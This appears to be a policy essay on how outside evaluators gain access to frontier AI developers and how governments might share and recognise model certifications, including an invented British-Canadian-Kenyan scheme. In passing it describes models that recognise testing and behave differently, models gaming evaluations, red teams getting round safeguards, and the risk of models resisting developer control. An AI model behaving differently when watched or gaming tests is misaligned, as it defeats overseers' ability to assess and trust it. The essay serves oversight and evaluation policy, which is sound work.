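In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the first team to receive such access came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

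The developer chose the evaluator in every case. The terms of three of the agreements differ in other respects.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, some internal tests and many transcripts |
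| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories and decides what falls in them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. An evaluator's right to say that information is missing matters almost as much. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material was important to the conclusions. Apollo and Transluce negotiated similar rights with OpenAI. A foreign government reading such a report can at least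 learn whether important evidence was withheld.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to its principles as described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a government that relies on the published report wouldn't learn of the flaw until the delay ended.

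In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't meet the promise made by OpenAI's chief executive.

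Funding complicates evaluators' independence here, as it did in Gujarat. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although its own criteria say that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. By 15 December, it plans to propose how governments could support them.

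### Why a model is harder to certify than a device

A certifier can describe a hip implant by its materials and dimensions, but a foreign authority learns much less from an AI model's name, because the same model behaves differently with different instructions, tools or filters. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that an evaluator who tests a model alone may miss the effect of the "harness", the software that turns it into an agent. With a better harness, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one. A developer or customer could therefore make a certified model more dangerous without changing the model.

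Models also change faster than certifiers usually work. Medical device certificates in Europe last up to five years, but OpenAI may replace some of the models in Transluce's pilot before its six weeks are over. Certifying the company's procedures as well as its models would help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed several companies' internal use of AI and was designed to be repeated periodically, regardless of new model releases. The companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, but also approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

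Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. This resembles Volkswagen's defeat device, except that no engineer has to program it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. More realistic tests help, as do records of what a model did in real use, where there was no test to recognise. Access to those records is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company.

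Institutes also have reason to keep their tests secret, because a developer can train a model to pass published tests, deliberately or by accident. A foreign authority then has to trust a score without seeing the questions. Institutes could exchange tests confidentially, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a country may never share tests based on classified knowledge of weapons.

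Evaluators can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A certificate with only the words "below the threshold" would not record this disagreement.

### The conditions behind the December cyber result

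Test results that the British institute reported in December show how much a certificate would need to explain. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that its designers had hardened and had not deliberately made vulnerable. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI's Most Challenging* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

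This is strong evidence of what the two newer models can do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with them, for reasons the institute disclosed.

| Condition in the test | Why another country needs to know it |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | The public version might refuse, unless a user gets round its safeguards |
| Nobody was defending the network | A security team might notice the intrusion and stop it |
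| A setup error gave the models extra starting access | They might find it harder to break in from the intended starting point |
| The tests covered named versions | GPT-5.6 Sol's failure was no guide to its successors |

Without these details, governments could misuse the result. One might ban a service whose safeguards work well. Another might look only at tests with safeguards on and let the developer store the model carelessly, even though a thief could run it without safeguards.

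Test errors can also make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Extra starting access can exaggerate the danger, which could lead to an unfair refusal. A model could also receive a certificate it doesn't deserve because faulty test computers, like those in the joint exercise, made it look safer. A certificate should therefore list known errors and whether each one probably made the model look more or less dangerous.

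A shared evaluation should also report the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent, so 12 runs without a success would be weak reassurance against an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

### Certifying countries or grading audits

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries, which would avoid much of this detail. An international organisation would check whether a country's oversight of AI met common standards. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised computing hardware to those countries.

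This approach is attractive because a lenient country would suffer some of the consequences of its leniency, unlike in Europe's medical device system. But a trade ban punishes a whole economy for one regulator's failings, so the organisation might hesitate to withdraw a certificate. Customs officers also can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported pump. And a coalition without the United States and China would mainly deny itself their products. A country certificate would also be a poor guide to any particular model. For example, an inspector who judged Europe's car approval authorities by their laws before 2015 would probably have passed most of them.

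In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose auditing companies at four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Governments could recognise each other's audits up to an agreed level, much as Common Criteria members do. The levels would also stop a developer from presenting a brief audit as a thorough one. However, they grade only how thorough the audit is, so a high-level audit could still find that a model is dangerous.

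Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Companies seldom make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, nobody has settled how to measure it, and good scores may only mean that a model learned to game the tests in training. She worries that talk of auditing is premature, and wants evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards. Brundage and colleagues could reply that companies will never publish their most sensitive evidence, and that auditors can already check whether monitoring covers every internal agent. Both can be right, since auditors can verify that sort of control now, but nobody can measure enough to certify that a model won't resist its developers.

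*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends starting with internal monitoring, the permissions companies give their agents, and model alignment. It also calls for continuous assessment and detailed reports at least quarterly. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, so they would not meet that standard unless renewed.

Of the newer proposals for recognition across borders, Rasser's US review agency comes closest to a government scheme. Countries could already make a more modest start with AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If institutes in several countries asked for the same description, each could judge a foreign report for itself before any of them promised to accept its conclusions.

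### An invented release in Britain, Canada and Kenya

Suppose Britain, Canada and Kenya agree to share the evaluation of a new model before a developer offers it to their residents as a hosted service. All three took part in the joint exercise, but the agreement, results and numbers here are invented. The British government currently opposes a testing law, so its participation is an assumption too.

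The developer first enters the model in a register that all three governments can read, listing its exact version, tools, filters and planned uses. A joint office then draws an evaluator at random from an approved list, excluding any that recently had a contract with the developer. The developer pays a fixed fee into a common fund, and the office pays the evaluator regardless of the result. A second institute repeats a randomly chosen fifth of the tests.

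The shared assessment has five parts:

1. Specialists test whether the model gives serious help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, with safeguards off and then on.
2. The model attacks a simulated network 50 times with safeguards off, and then another network with active defenders.
3. A skilled team spends 200 hours trying to get round the safeguards on the version that customers will use.
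4. The model works as an agent on 500 tasks in English involving private data and possible fraud, and people review a sample of the results.
5. The evaluator works inside the company to check how it monitors its own agents and whether training produced any serious incidents.

The model breaks into the undefended network in 45 of its 50 runs. The three governments had agreed that a model with this capability could still be released, but only if its safeguards withstood the full 200 hours. The team gets round them in 60 hours. The office refuses the certificate and records the version, the failed part and the reason in the register, but not how the team got round the safeguards. The developer can't quietly take the same version to Canada, because Canadian officials see the refusal as soon as the British do. It can appeal, and the office then draws another evaluator to repeat the disputed part.

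Instead, the developer adds a second filter. The model hasn't changed, so results from the first two parts remain valid for any tests run with safeguards off. The first team tries its method again, a new team gets its own 200 hours, and evaluators repeat some ordinary tasks to check whether the filter has broken anything. Neither team gets past the safeguards, and the model receives its baseline certificate.

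Canada adds nothing to the shared assessment. Kenya adds 300 tasks in Kiswahili, mostly on mobile payments, and requires a pass rate of 75 percent. A judge model passes 80 percent, but Kenyan reviewers pass only 64 percent because the agent sometimes sends money after a fraudulent request. Kenya therefore allows the service only with its payment tool switched off. The finding goes into the register, and Britain and Canada can decide whether to protect their own Kiswahili speakers in the same way. Kenya repeats its test if the developer fixes the fault with a filter, but the shared assessment starts again if the developer retrains the model.

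Britain adds a classified test of whether the model could help attack particular systems in the British power grid. Staff with security clearance run it on government premises and ask for one more restriction. They tell Canada and Kenya which type of risk led to the restriction, but don't share the questions or the answers. Neither country has to adopt the restriction. Because a secret test could be used as a pretext for protecting British companies, the restriction lapses after 90 days unless a cleared official outside the testing team confirms it. The developer learns at least which behaviour it must change, which is more than Anthropic learned from the American government's letter in June 2026.

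The certificate doesn't survive every update.

| Event | What evaluators repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Everything, starting with the parts most likely to change |
| New tools, or permission to work longer without supervision | The network and agent tests |
| A changed filter, or a newly discovered way round one | The attack on the safeguards |
| A serious incident inside the company | The review of the company's monitoring |
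| Six months without any of these | A sample, using the latest test methods |

Following the first row would be expensive for a developer that retrains its model every few weeks. The office could approve minor updates under an agreed procedure, as the European Common Criteria scheme does for patches, and check a random selection afterwards. Nobody yet knows how to tell reliably which updates are minor in effect, because even a little extra training can remove a safeguard.

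Recognition would cover the shared scores and the conditions that produced them. It would not cover Kenya's language result, Britain's classified result, or any overall opinion on whether the model might someday resist human control. Each country would still decide for itself whether to allow the service. This scope is narrow, but the joint exercises don't yet justify a broader one.

### Which parts have a precedent

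| Element | Precedent | Untested for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests in several languages | The network's third exercise | Using the scores to permit or refuse a release |
| Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat tests | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Finding enough qualified evaluators without conflicts of interest |
| Shared refusals | European rules on medical devices | A developer that abandons a version before registering it |
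| One company audit for several governments | The single audit programme for medical devices | Full access to a developer's internal systems on governments' terms |
| Separate national security test | Defence additions to American cloud assessments | A secret restriction that foreign partners can't examine |
| New assessment after a change | Certified IT products | Deciding which model updates matter |

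The measure in the second row may be the hardest to carry out. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule against recent contracts would exclude one of the most experienced evaluators from many draws. A longer list of evaluators would help, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But evaluators trained with a developer's money may have the same conflict of interest, which is a good reason for governments to fund some of the training.

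The three countries would also need the developer's consent, or enough customers to make refusal costly. The developer could release the model in the United States and leave Kenya out. Kenya would have more influence if Britain and Canada also refused the service until the shared assessment was complete. The arrangement would work only for hosted services, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the filters, and governments can't recall the copies by refusing the model later.
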